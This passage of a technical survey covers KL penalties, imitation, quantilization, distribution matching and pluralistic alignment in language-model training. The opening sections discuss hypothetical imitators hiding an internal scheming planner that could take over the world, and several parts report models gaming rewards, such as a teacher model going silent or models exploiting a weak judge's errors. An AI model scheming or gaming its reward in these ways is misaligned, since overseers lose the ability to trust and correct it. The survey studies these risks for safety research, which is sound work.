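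Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. A learner that favors short descriptions might choose "achieve this goal in the best possible way" over "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first is often shorter. They reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and in most of that data people plainly act like people. A description in which people always act like people is shorter than one that adds a few special contexts where they plan perfectly. Even the most careful human work also doesn't look like perfect planning, since someone who spends hours on the wording of a paragraph doesn't seize the world's resources to make sure it comes out well.

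Krueger and the post's author had already debated this in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*. The author argued that an ideal predictor would immediately discard the hypothesis of a superhuman planner, because such a planner would have tried to take over the world and the people in the data did not. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was thinking of a neural network, which might first learn planning in general and only later add human limits and habits, leaving "a dangerous window of time" in between.

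This risk depends on whether the imitator's deviations from human behavior are independent. Suppose taking control of the world requires 50 inhuman steps, and the imitator takes each one with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all 50 is 10^-300 if the steps are independent, but it could be close to one in a million if a single planner inside the model causes them all. Training would hardly penalize either case, because a one-in-a-million behavior adds almost nothing to the loss. Close imitation on average is therefore not enough for safety, and Cohen and Hutter also have to argue that no such planner forms.

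Cohen and Hutter make that argument against several proposals. In one of them, part of the network has its own goals and lets the rest imitate people until training ends. During training, this part would only approve the imitation every time. A constant "yes" could do the same, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with something more useful. They say this argument is not conclusive, and that some network designs complicate it.

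A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the more practical objection that an imitator good enough to be safe has to reproduce many human details, including quirks irrelevant to the task, while a system trained for results can ignore them. When writing a phishing email, for example, an imitator models a person guessing how the target will react, but a system trained for results can model the target directly. Reward training might therefore produce dangerous systems before imitation produces useful ones.

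### Why a penalty may fail to hold a model to human behavior

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that only imitate, and they consider reward-trained systems that plan far ahead a serious danger. Developers make chatbots by applying reward training to an imitator. The KL penalty is supposed to preserve the imitator's safety by discouraging the chatbot from doing things the imitator wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may fail.

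Likelihood training makes the forward KL from people to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the reverse KL from the trained model to the imitator small. Together, they still don't guarantee that the trained model is close to people. Suppose people never perform some act, but the imitator performs it 0.5% of the time because it had too little data to rule the act out. The forward KL from people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A trained model identical to the imitator has a KL of zero to the imitator but an infinite KL to people.

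Their main theorem extends this to an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each additional bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. Compare two descriptions of a person:

- The person will go on behaving as usual.
- The person will behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and will then do whatever earns the most reward.

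Both descriptions fit the past equally well, so past data cannot change their relative weight. If the second is 100 bits longer, the predictor still gives it at least 2^-100 times the weight of the first. A trained model that follows the second description once the event occurs therefore has a total KL divergence of at most about 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats. This penalty does not recur, because the predictor assigns more probability to the strange behavior after seeing some of it. Averaged over a million tokens, 69 nats is less than 0.0001 per token.

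More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, some simple events happen for the first time, so the simplest event that has still never happened takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

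The problem also arises with a limit on total variation distance instead of KL divergence. The only actions that become more likely than under the reference are then those that maximize the reward, even if the reference perfectly copies a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

### The silent teacher

The ideal predictor can't run on any real computer, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. The base version of Mixtral, an openly released model, wrote a student's lines in a conversation. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The teacher had a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty, and could diverge from the same base model by up to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation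 of 256 tokens.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student usually replied with nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5 out of 1. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines, so more empty replies fitted into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model also assigned high probability to silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction with moderate success.

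GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Making the conversations longer with the same total KL budget did not weaken the effect. Silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversations with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL of an answer instead of the KL per token.

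A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher is further from people than from the base model, as their theory predicts. But this is a guess about text that nobody has counted, and the web contains blank forms and broken transcripts as well as real lessons. The experiment also doesn't test the part of the theory in which the model switches to a behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward. Silence is simple for other reasons.

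### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the imitator. The new imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any description of the person that is still reasonably plausible. Suppose one description gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The cautious imitator gives them 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person what to do the remaining 10% of the time.

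If the true description is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Lowering the person's probabilities can't reduce the reverse KL, so a model within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The principle becomes "don't do anything I mightn't do". Unlike an ordinary mode-covering imitator, which leaves some probability on any action it can't rule out, this one removes any probability it can't confirm.

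The drawback is that people have to be available to answer the imitator's requests. An earlier theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. This would allow, for example, a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently, so there is no experiment with it. Several neural networks could stand in for the set of descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying near human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

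### Choosing from the best of what people do

Quantilization is a compromise between imitation and maximization. A maximizer picks the option with the highest score, however rare it is among people. A quantilizer, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it, ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction s of a base distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. It imitates the base distribution when s = 1 and approaches picking the best option in that distribution as s shrinks.

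If p(x) is the base probability of option x, the quantilizer chooses x with a probability of at most p(x)/s. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/s) Σ p(x) c(x).

A quantilizer with s = 1% does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, even if the score ignores harm completely. If people cause an accident once in a million tries, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000.

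A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee. This quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but another model with the same divergence can cause the same accident 38% of the time. A KL limit restricts only the average log ratio, so a model can stay close to the base on common behavior and make one rare act far more likely. The quantilizer's limit applies to every act separately. It therefore also rules out the strategy that Kwa and colleagues describe for heavy-tailed errors, in which a model earns an enormous score by giving a few extremely rare answers far more often.

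*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some places. The agent visits every place, then settles in one chosen at random from those with observed rewards above a threshold. Suppose observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 1% of places show a high reward but have a real reward of zero. With a threshold of 0.9, which is the best choice in this case, the agent picks from a tenth of all places, and at most a tenth of those have false rewards. Its expected real reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas an agent that goes to the highest observed reward may get nothing.

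The guarantee weakens when a model acts many times. If it picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 10^10 times more likely, a limit too loose to offer much protection. Ranking whole sequences avoids this but requires the developer to evaluate complete plans. The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution actually used. If that is a learned imitator that does something inhuman once in 22,000 tries, a quantilizer with s = 1% could do it once in 220. *Just Imitate Humans?* speaks favorably of quantilization but lists long sequences of actions and an approximate human model as open questions.

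### How much safety the penalty provides in practice

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another forum post, observes that bizarre solutions were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and seem less common in language models. Its standard example of such a solution is a machine that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing up the building. The post suggests that newer training algorithms may help because they limit how much training changes the probabilities of actions. Ideally, according to the post, they would limit changes in outcomes instead, because a small change in actions can have a large effect. Several of the limits it lists also compare a model only with its own previous version, so thousands of small updates can still take the model far from human text.

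A commenter replied that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps a model from writing gibberish but does little to constrain the model's long-term plans, so the model can write well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

An experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports the reply. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned from a weaker AI judge's scores, with penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and a stronger judge evaluated the results. With every penalty, the trained models exploited the weaker judge's errors in much the same way. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in 2023.

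The size of the penalty helps explain this. Suppose the reference model gives padded, overconfident answers 1% of the time and the judge overrates them. Always answering that way has a KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per answer. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points of reward, so the model gains whenever the judge overrates these answers by more than that. At β = 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.005 points. A much larger β would prevent this behavior, but also most of the improvement the developer wants from training.

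Other researchers try to make the reward more reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward flat regions, where small changes in the model's parameters barely change the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. The method did better than a KL penalty in several kinds of training. It won more comparisons judged by GPT, and on mathematics problems it kept models from focusing too much on the format of their answers. The paper also found that periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards. Each reset loosens the model's tie to the original human text, which suggests that the penalty can help for reasons other than keeping the model close to that text.

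*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward, so the paper recommends correcting the reward first. That is good advice for errors a developer can anticipate, but some limit on strange behavior remains useful for the others. Lambert reports that such limits are returning as models learn to use tools on a large scale. But the new limits restrict drift from the version of the model that produced the training answers, so they do not keep the model close to human text.

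## Can training keep the range of good answers without keeping the bad ones?

Limiting how far training can move a model preserves its good and bad answers alike. To keep only the good ones, developers have to build that distinction into training, and they have tried to do so by changing the target distribution, the divergence that measures the model's distance from it, or the text the model learns from. MARA and preference matching change the target, while verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. Whatever the method, a person or program has to decide which answers are good.

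### Setting proportions directly

An ordinary reward scores one text at a time, so it can't express a wish about all the texts together, such as that half of the scientists in a model's biographies should be women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, proposed a method for such wishes, generative distributional control. The developer picks features φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can detect, and sets the average that each should have over all the model's outputs. For a yes-or-no feature, an average of 1 makes it compulsory and an average of 0.5 asks for it half the time. Many distributions satisfy such conditions. The target is the one with the smallest KL(p‖a), where a is the original model, and it has the form

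p(x) = a(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …) / Z.

This is the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, with a language model as the starting point. They measured the averages from drivers, whereas here the developer chooses them. A computer finds the λs by drawing texts from the original model and adjusting the weight given to each text until the weighted averages match the chosen ones.

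*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) applies this to a model that writes biographies. The original model wrote about a scientist 1.8% of the time and about a woman scientist 0.14% of the time. The goal was for every biography to be about a scientist and for half of them to be about women. The ideal target therefore multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman scientist by 0.5/0.0014, or about 357. It multiplies the probability of every other scientist's biography by about 30 and sets the probability of all other texts to zero.

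Any two biographies of women scientists keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model, so the variety within each group survives. A model that alternated between one fixed biography of a woman and one of a man would also satisfy both conditions, but it would be much further from the original. In the experiment, 99.8% of the biographies were about scientists and 49.5% were about women. The procedure took a lot of computation because it kept only about one draft in a thousand.

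The developer sets the share of women here, rather than deriving it from how often women appear in human writing or from human approval. A classifier determines which texts count as biographies of scientists. If it recognizes physicists but not botanists, the target will leave out botanists.

### Fitting the target with different divergences

The formula for p gives the relative weight of any text but doesn't generate text, so a model has to learn to produce texts in the right proportions. Khalifa and colleagues trained the model with the forward KL. The model generates texts, and training raises the log-probability of each text x in proportion to p(x)/q(x), where q is the distribution that produced the texts. This amounts to likelihood training on the model's own texts, weighted to resemble samples from the target.

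Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, showed that the same procedure works for other f-divergences if the weight changes. For the reverse KL, the weight is log[p(x)/q(x)], up to a constant. They tested four divergences, mostly on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

One task required every text to contain a given word, such as "Wikileaks", which the original model used in about eight texts per million. At the start of training, the forward KL gives a weight of 125,000 to a text with that word and zero to a text without it, so almost all samples have no effect on the model and a very rare one causes a very large update. The reverse KL doesn't work with this target because the weight of a text without the word is minus infinity. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average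 of the two, gives more manageable weights of about 11 and −0.7.

On the word tasks, models trained with the forward KL ended further from the target than those trained with the alternatives, even when Go and colleagues measured the distance by the forward KL itself. They suspect the erratic weights were responsible. When the goal was positive sentiment, the reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the least variety. Across all the tasks, the forward KL tended toward low scores and high variety, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a better balance. The objectives ranked the same in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

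Go and colleagues also tried a target that the model had the capacity to match. Training with reverse KL still reduced the model's entropy early on, but the model later regained it and covered the rest of the target, as the theory predicts.

Training can fall short of a target even when the target is well chosen. In another task, a classifier rated how favorably texts portrayed a religious group. Texts about Muslims started with an average rating of 0.385, and the target was 0.568, the rating for texts about Christians. Training raised the ratio of the first rating to the second from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, closing a little over a third of the gap.

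### Changing the penalty

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) changed the divergence in DPO's penalty. DPO computes a score for each answer from how much training has changed the answer's probability, and adjusts the probabilities until these scores fit the judges' choices. In the generalized method, f-DPO, the choice of divergence determines how the score is computed.

Let u be an answer's probability in the trained model divided by its probability in the reference model. The inferred score is β ln u plus a constant with the usual reverse-KL penalty, and −β/u plus a constant with a forward-KL penalty. Raising u from 1 to 10 adds 2.3β to the score under the reverse KL and 0.9β under the forward KL. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds another 2.3β under the reverse KL but only 0.09β under the forward KL. Under the forward KL, making an already favored answer even more common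 therefore adds little to its score.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a public dataset of human comparisons and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt.

| Penalty | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy | Share of distinct two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

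The forward KL gave the most variety, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have kept its variety because it learned little about what the judges preferred, in which case it kept bad answers too. The same β also restrains a model more under some divergences than others, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effect of its strength.

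A newer test in mathematics also favored the reverse KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) modified GRPO so that it penalizes each token for its own drift and the drift that follows. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with the reverse KL and the forward KL as the penalty, then counted how many problems it solved at least once in 16 tries. The model solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, with the reverse KL and 75.6% with the forward KL. The reverse KL gave better results on five of six test sets. The exception was the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, where the model solved 11.8% with the reverse KL and 18.9% with the forward KL.

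A model that has several ways to solve a problem should benefit from 16 tries, so this result counts against the idea that a forward-KL penalty adds useful variety. Yao and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps entropy higher than mathematics needs. But a technical detail mattered even more than the direction of the KL penalty. When they subtracted a rough average from the penalty, the reverse KL's result on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 68.3%, below the forward KL's 75.2% with the same change. These results come from one small model, so they don't settle which direction is better.

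In distillation, small effects of the KL direction can accumulate. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, using a version of the same model as the teacher. The teacher received extra feedback on how to solve each problem, which makes answers less varied. The student copied these answers, and the next teacher was derived from the student. With the reverse KL, entropy collapsed. An equal mix of forward and reverse KL kept it stable, provided that the teacher changed slowly. When entropy didn't collapse, test performance differed by only a few percentage points between settings. A developer can therefore use the divergence to control variety, but the teacher still determines which answers count as good.

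### Matching a distribution of rewards

Other researchers argue that training should match a whole distribution of good answers instead of maximizing the average score. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from a target proportional to exp(βr), so that answers with equal rewards are equally likely. In this formula β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. To make the method work on long answers, they add the reference model, and the target becomes proportional to

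π_ref(x) exp(βr(x)).

This is the same target as in ordinary reward training with a KL penalty. FlowRL's β of 15 corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/15, or about 0.067. Zhu and colleagues also fit it by the reverse KL, through a squared error:

[log Z + log q(x) − βr(x) − log π_ref(x)]².

The error is zero when the model matches the target, and a small network learns to estimate log Z.

When a checker marks answers as correct or wrong, this target keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model and nearly eliminates the wrong ones. FlowRL rescales the rewards in each group of answers to a standard deviation of 1. If half the answers are correct, the rewards for correct and wrong answers then differ by 2, and the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^30.

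Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL improved average results on six mathematics tests by 10.0% over GRPO and produced substantially more varied solutions. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, however, reports experiments in which FlowRL did worse than GRPO on mathematics. That paper proposes its own method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), as an approximation to the forward KL.

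DMPO has the model write eight answers to each problem, then assigns each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's score and α = 1/15. The target share for an answer that scores 0.9 is about 4.5 times that for one that scores 0.8, and equally good answers have equal target shares however common they are. The method adds the squared difference between these target shares and the model's own shares to the GRPO objective. The paper uses a squared difference because the gradient of the forward KL can become extremely large when the model's share of a good answer is close to zero.

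The main tests were hard optimization problems with many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short route through many cities. A program checked each solution and scored it against one from a standard algorithm. A score of 100% means equal quality, and an invalid solution scores zero.

| | GRPO | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization problems shown as images | 38.4% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
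| Optimization problems in text | 40.1% | not tested | 43.9% |
| Average over six mathematics tests | 42.5% | 40.2% | 44.5% |

All the models had about seven billion parameters. With 16 tries at each image problem, DMPO found better solutions than GRPO, reaching a quality of 58.3% compared with 51.9%. But DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO, and the paper doesn't directly measure how different the solutions were. Training on the matching term alone gave 38.5% on the image problems, practically the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining the matching term with GRPO.

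These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so it had no target distribution containing several good answers. DMPO may have done better because it added such a target, regardless of which divergence it used to fit the policy to that target.

DMPO also doesn't match real probabilities. It calculates each answer's share from the model's average log-probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good answers have 100 tokens each, with averages of −0.10 and −0.12. DMPO treats their shares as 50.5% and 49.5%, but the model is about seven times (e²) as likely to write the first. If the target gives one answer 4.5 times the share of the other, matching it exactly requires a gap of 1.5 nats per token, which over 100 tokens makes that answer about 10^65 times as likely. FlowRL's final version also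 divides log-probabilities by length, so it has a similar problem. A method can therefore match a broad distribution by its length-averaged measure while the model almost never writes the second-best answer.

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generation, where a prompt can have many acceptable pictures. The model makes 27 images for each prompt, and each image's training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of its target share to the model's share. On three tasks with the image model FLUX.1-dev, diversity was 9.1% higher on average than with the best earlier methods. The paper describes the method as mode-covering, but by Go and colleagues' formula, a log ratio applied to the model's own samples gives the gradient of the reverse KL. The result suggests that a reverse KL can preserve variety when its target is broad enough.

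FlowRL and DMPO use a checker to judge quality, and TMPO uses automatic image scores. None of them protects an answer that the model never samples. According to the DMPO paper, the method can't find the best solution by itself if none of the sampled answers is valid, and extending it to subjective rewards is an open problem.

### Teaching distributions through examples

Likelihood training copies the proportions in its data, so a developer can also change what the model learns by changing the data. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers. The tasks came from over 40 sources and ranged from people's varied preferences to random numbers. The model sees a description of a task and examples of answers, and likelihood training teaches it to give further answers from the same distribution.

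If the examples come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model should learn to assign heads a 70% probability. If they come from a person with unusual tastes, the model has to give that person's answer instead of its usual one.

Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary post-training made models worse at this kind of adjustment. Spectrum Tuning often improved on both the pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Its models covered more of the valid answers and came closer to the right proportions on datasets left out of training. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiment worked for the same reason, but Spectrum Tuning is meant to teach a general ability to follow whatever distribution the prompt describes. The people who supply and select the examples decide what counts as valid. If they include cruel answers, the objective does not filter them out.

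### Labeling the bad text instead of deleting it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues looked for a way for a model to learn from bad text without imitating it. In their most successful method, conditional training, a program scores each passage of the pretraining data and puts a good or bad label in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of passage. When people use it, the software supplies the good label.

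The labels split one distribution into two. In the earlier example, 5% of human replies to some question are cruel. If the labels are perfect and the model fits the data exactly, then under the good label it never gives a cruel reply, and it gives all the other replies in their old proportions. Generative distributional control with one compulsory feature has the same target.

Errors in the labels carry over to the model. If the program misses a tenth of the cruel replies, about 0.5% of the replies labeled good are cruel, and an accurate model will produce cruel replies at that rate. If the program wrongly flags half the harmless text in a minority dialect, the dialect's share of the text labeled good falls by about half.

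Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested whether small models could avoid producing toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. Conditional training reduced unwanted output by up to tenfold and preserved performance on ordinary language tasks. It also worked much better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. Automatic classifiers and rules, rather than people, were used to score how good the text was.

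### Adding examples of good conduct

Developers can also write new text to teach a model how to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on examples in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

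Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful because it improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behavior. This may be because many different habits produce the right answer in a narrow set of cases, while advice and explanations give the model more information about the reasons behind the answer. The experiment is stronger evidence for using broader examples than for this explanation.

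In this approach, Anthropic decides what good conduct is, and its documents and stories can express views that are rare in human writing. A mode-covering objective can teach such a view if the developer supplies enough text expressing it. But a model that misbehaves less may still have lost some of its range of good answers. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided examples quickly made one of two reasonable choices dominant, so a developer who adds examples of good conduct should include different reasonable choices and measure whether the model still makes them.

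| Method | What it changes | What it preserves | Measured cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative distributional control | The target, through chosen proportions | The original model's variety within each group | About 1,000 drafts for each biography kept |
| f-DPO with forward KL | The penalty | More varied wording | Preference accuracy of 54.3%, against 67.2% with reverse KL |
| FlowRL | How the model fits the target | Reference proportions among equally good answers | 2.3 points below GRPO in another group's mathematics tests |
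| DMPO | The objective, by adding target shares | Several good answers among those sampled | About 15% more time per training step than GRPO |
| Spectrum Tuning | The fine-tuning examples | The range of valid answers | Improvement in many cases but not all |
| Conditional training | Labels on the pretraining text | Proportions among text labeled good | Little loss on ordinary language tasks |
| *Teaching Claude Why* | The content of the training text | Good conduct in some new situations | No improvement on separate audits from cases resembling the test |

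## Which objective suits which kind of value?

A developer who decides which answers are good also has to decide what to do when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people give one answer to a question and 40% give another. The developer can match these proportions, so that the model gives the second answer 40% of the time, or pool the answers into one, for instance by majority. The developer can also judge the answers by a standard that doesn't depend on how many people gave them, or overrule some people by excluding their answer, however common it is. The right choice can't be determined from the split alone, because a 60–40 split can come from a mistake, a difference in taste or a moral disagreement.

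### Why people's answers differ

Suppose 40% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't kill viruses, so a patient gains nothing from a chatbot that gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. Taking the majority answer works here, but it would fail if 60% held the misconception. The developer has to judge the answers against medical evidence, and reward training with a reliable checker is well suited to that.

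When the evidence is incomplete, the model should report how likely each answer is. The share of people who believe an answer is a poor estimate of its probability. If trials suggest that a drug has a 70% chance of working, a hundred well-informed doctors might all bet that it works. That share is still useful to someone who wants to know what people believe, such as a health agency planning a leaflet.

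Taste is different because no answer is mistaken. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts naming the president of the United States with choosing between two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in couplets and one in looser verse. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the couplets. A model that matches this proportion by writing couplets 60% of the time, without knowing who is asking, pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of readers. A model that always writes couplets pleases 60%, and one that first asks each reader which they prefer could please everyone.

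So if all that matters is whether each reader likes the poem, matching proportions is worse than always writing what the majority prefers. Random variety can still be worthwhile, since someone who reads ten goldfish poems may tire of couplets. But the most important thing for a model to learn from differences in taste is who likes what. Likelihood training can teach this if the examples include information about the reader.

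For an example of moral disagreement, consider a widow with dementia who keeps asking her daughter when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. Suppose 55% of people would comfort the mother with a lie because they don't want her to grieve afresh every day, and 45% would tell her the truth each time because they think she is still owed honesty. No test will settle this question, unlike the one about antibiotics. It also differs from the poems, because each side thinks the other is wrong and the mother bears the consequences.

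*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that preference data hide this difference. The data can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but they leave out the reasons, so a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste. People who know each other's reasons can argue, and sometimes one persuades the other. A model should therefore learn the reasons along with the preferences. Ordinary human text contains many of these reasons, which is an advantage of likelihood training over learning from comparisons alone.

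Finally, some people do things that nearly everyone rejects. Suppose a man asks an online forum how to read his former girlfriend's messages without her knowledge, and 5% of the replies tell him. Here approval is a better guide than frequency, and a developer should overrule the 5%. The model still has to learn about such spying, because the woman may ask how to tell whether someone is reading her messages. Labeling the bad replies, as in conditional training, is therefore better than deleting them.

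Near-universal approval can also be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. Edelman and colleagues add that in a record of preferences, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change rather than progress. A developer who excluded every unpopular moral view would have excluded those of the early abolitionists. It is safer to rule out acts that harm someone who hasn't agreed to them, and to leave unpopular arguments open to discussion.

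People also disagree about which kind of question they are answering. Some see eating meat as a matter of taste, others as a serious wrong. Counting their answers doesn't settle which kind it is, so a developer who chooses how to treat the question takes a position on it.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who differ:

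- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a particular view or perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Likelihood training aims at distributional pluralism, if the data come from the right population. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a survey before asking real people. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that the model will express a harmful view more often the more common that view is. They also ask whose distribution a general chatbot should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalized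 groups as candidates, and warns that matched proportions can seem neutral while hiding the social processes that produced them.

Overton pluralism requires only a decision about which views to include. On the dementia question, a reply would present both views even if the split were 85–15. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They allow developers to add restrictions, such as safety rules. Without a further restriction, the second condition would admit the belief that antibiotics cure colds. Developers therefore have to separate factual errors from moral disagreements first, or the model will create a false balance between errors and facts, a danger Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest stating how much support each answer has. For a factual question,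 that should mean the strength of the evidence rather than the number of believers.

Steerable pluralism suits differences in taste, and it also lets the daughter ask how a nurse or a strict believer in honesty would answer. Developers have to decide which views a model may adopt, and broad labels such as nationality invite stereotypes. Checking only the answers may not show whether the model has adopted a view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed the decision policies of different organizations. In one field, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organization's.

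*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes that these aims also need different evidence. A survey can show how common each view is, but not which views are defensible. A model that changes its answer on request may still misrepresent the requested view.

### Variety across replies and within a reply

Two hypothetical chatbots answer the daughter's question. The first recommends only the comforting lie in 55% of its replies and only the truth in the other 45%. The second gives every user the same reply, explaining why many people would comfort the mother with a lie, why others would tell her the truth, and that some would avoid the question by inviting her to talk about her husband.

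The first chatbot matches the human proportions exactly. The second chatbot's replies have zero entropy, so any two of them agree, whereas two people agree only about half the time. By the collision measure from the survey experiments, the second chatbot is half as diverse as people. But each of its users learns about both views, while each user of the first chatbot learns about only one. A diversity score that compares replies can't measure this difference.

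*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found a similar pattern in a real model. It compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 questions about controversial topics, drawing five answers to each. The chat model's answers to a question had more words in common (an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model) and were about eleven times as long. They also presented both sides much more often than the base model's answers, most of which took one side.

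On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for useful information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. They found little, because answers with much new content tended to be unhelpful. GPT-4 judged how helpful each answer was and how much of its meaning the chat model had covered. GPT-4 is a chat model too, so it may have rated some unusual but worthwhile answers as unhelpful. The study still shows that part of the apparent loss of diversity occurs because the chat model puts into a single reply what used to be spread across several.

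That approach doesn't help someone simulating a survey, where each answer must be a single option. Sorensen and colleagues found that in nearly all the models they tested, post-training moved the distribution of such answers further from the human one.

Reward training can teach a model to include several views in one reply if the score favors doing so. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to do this, while an earlier system combined the outputs of several models. A mode-seeking objective can therefore produce a wide-ranging reply, just as it can produce a good list of five different jokes. But ordinary human ratings may not be enough to teach this, since Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers.

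### Advice by lot or by majority

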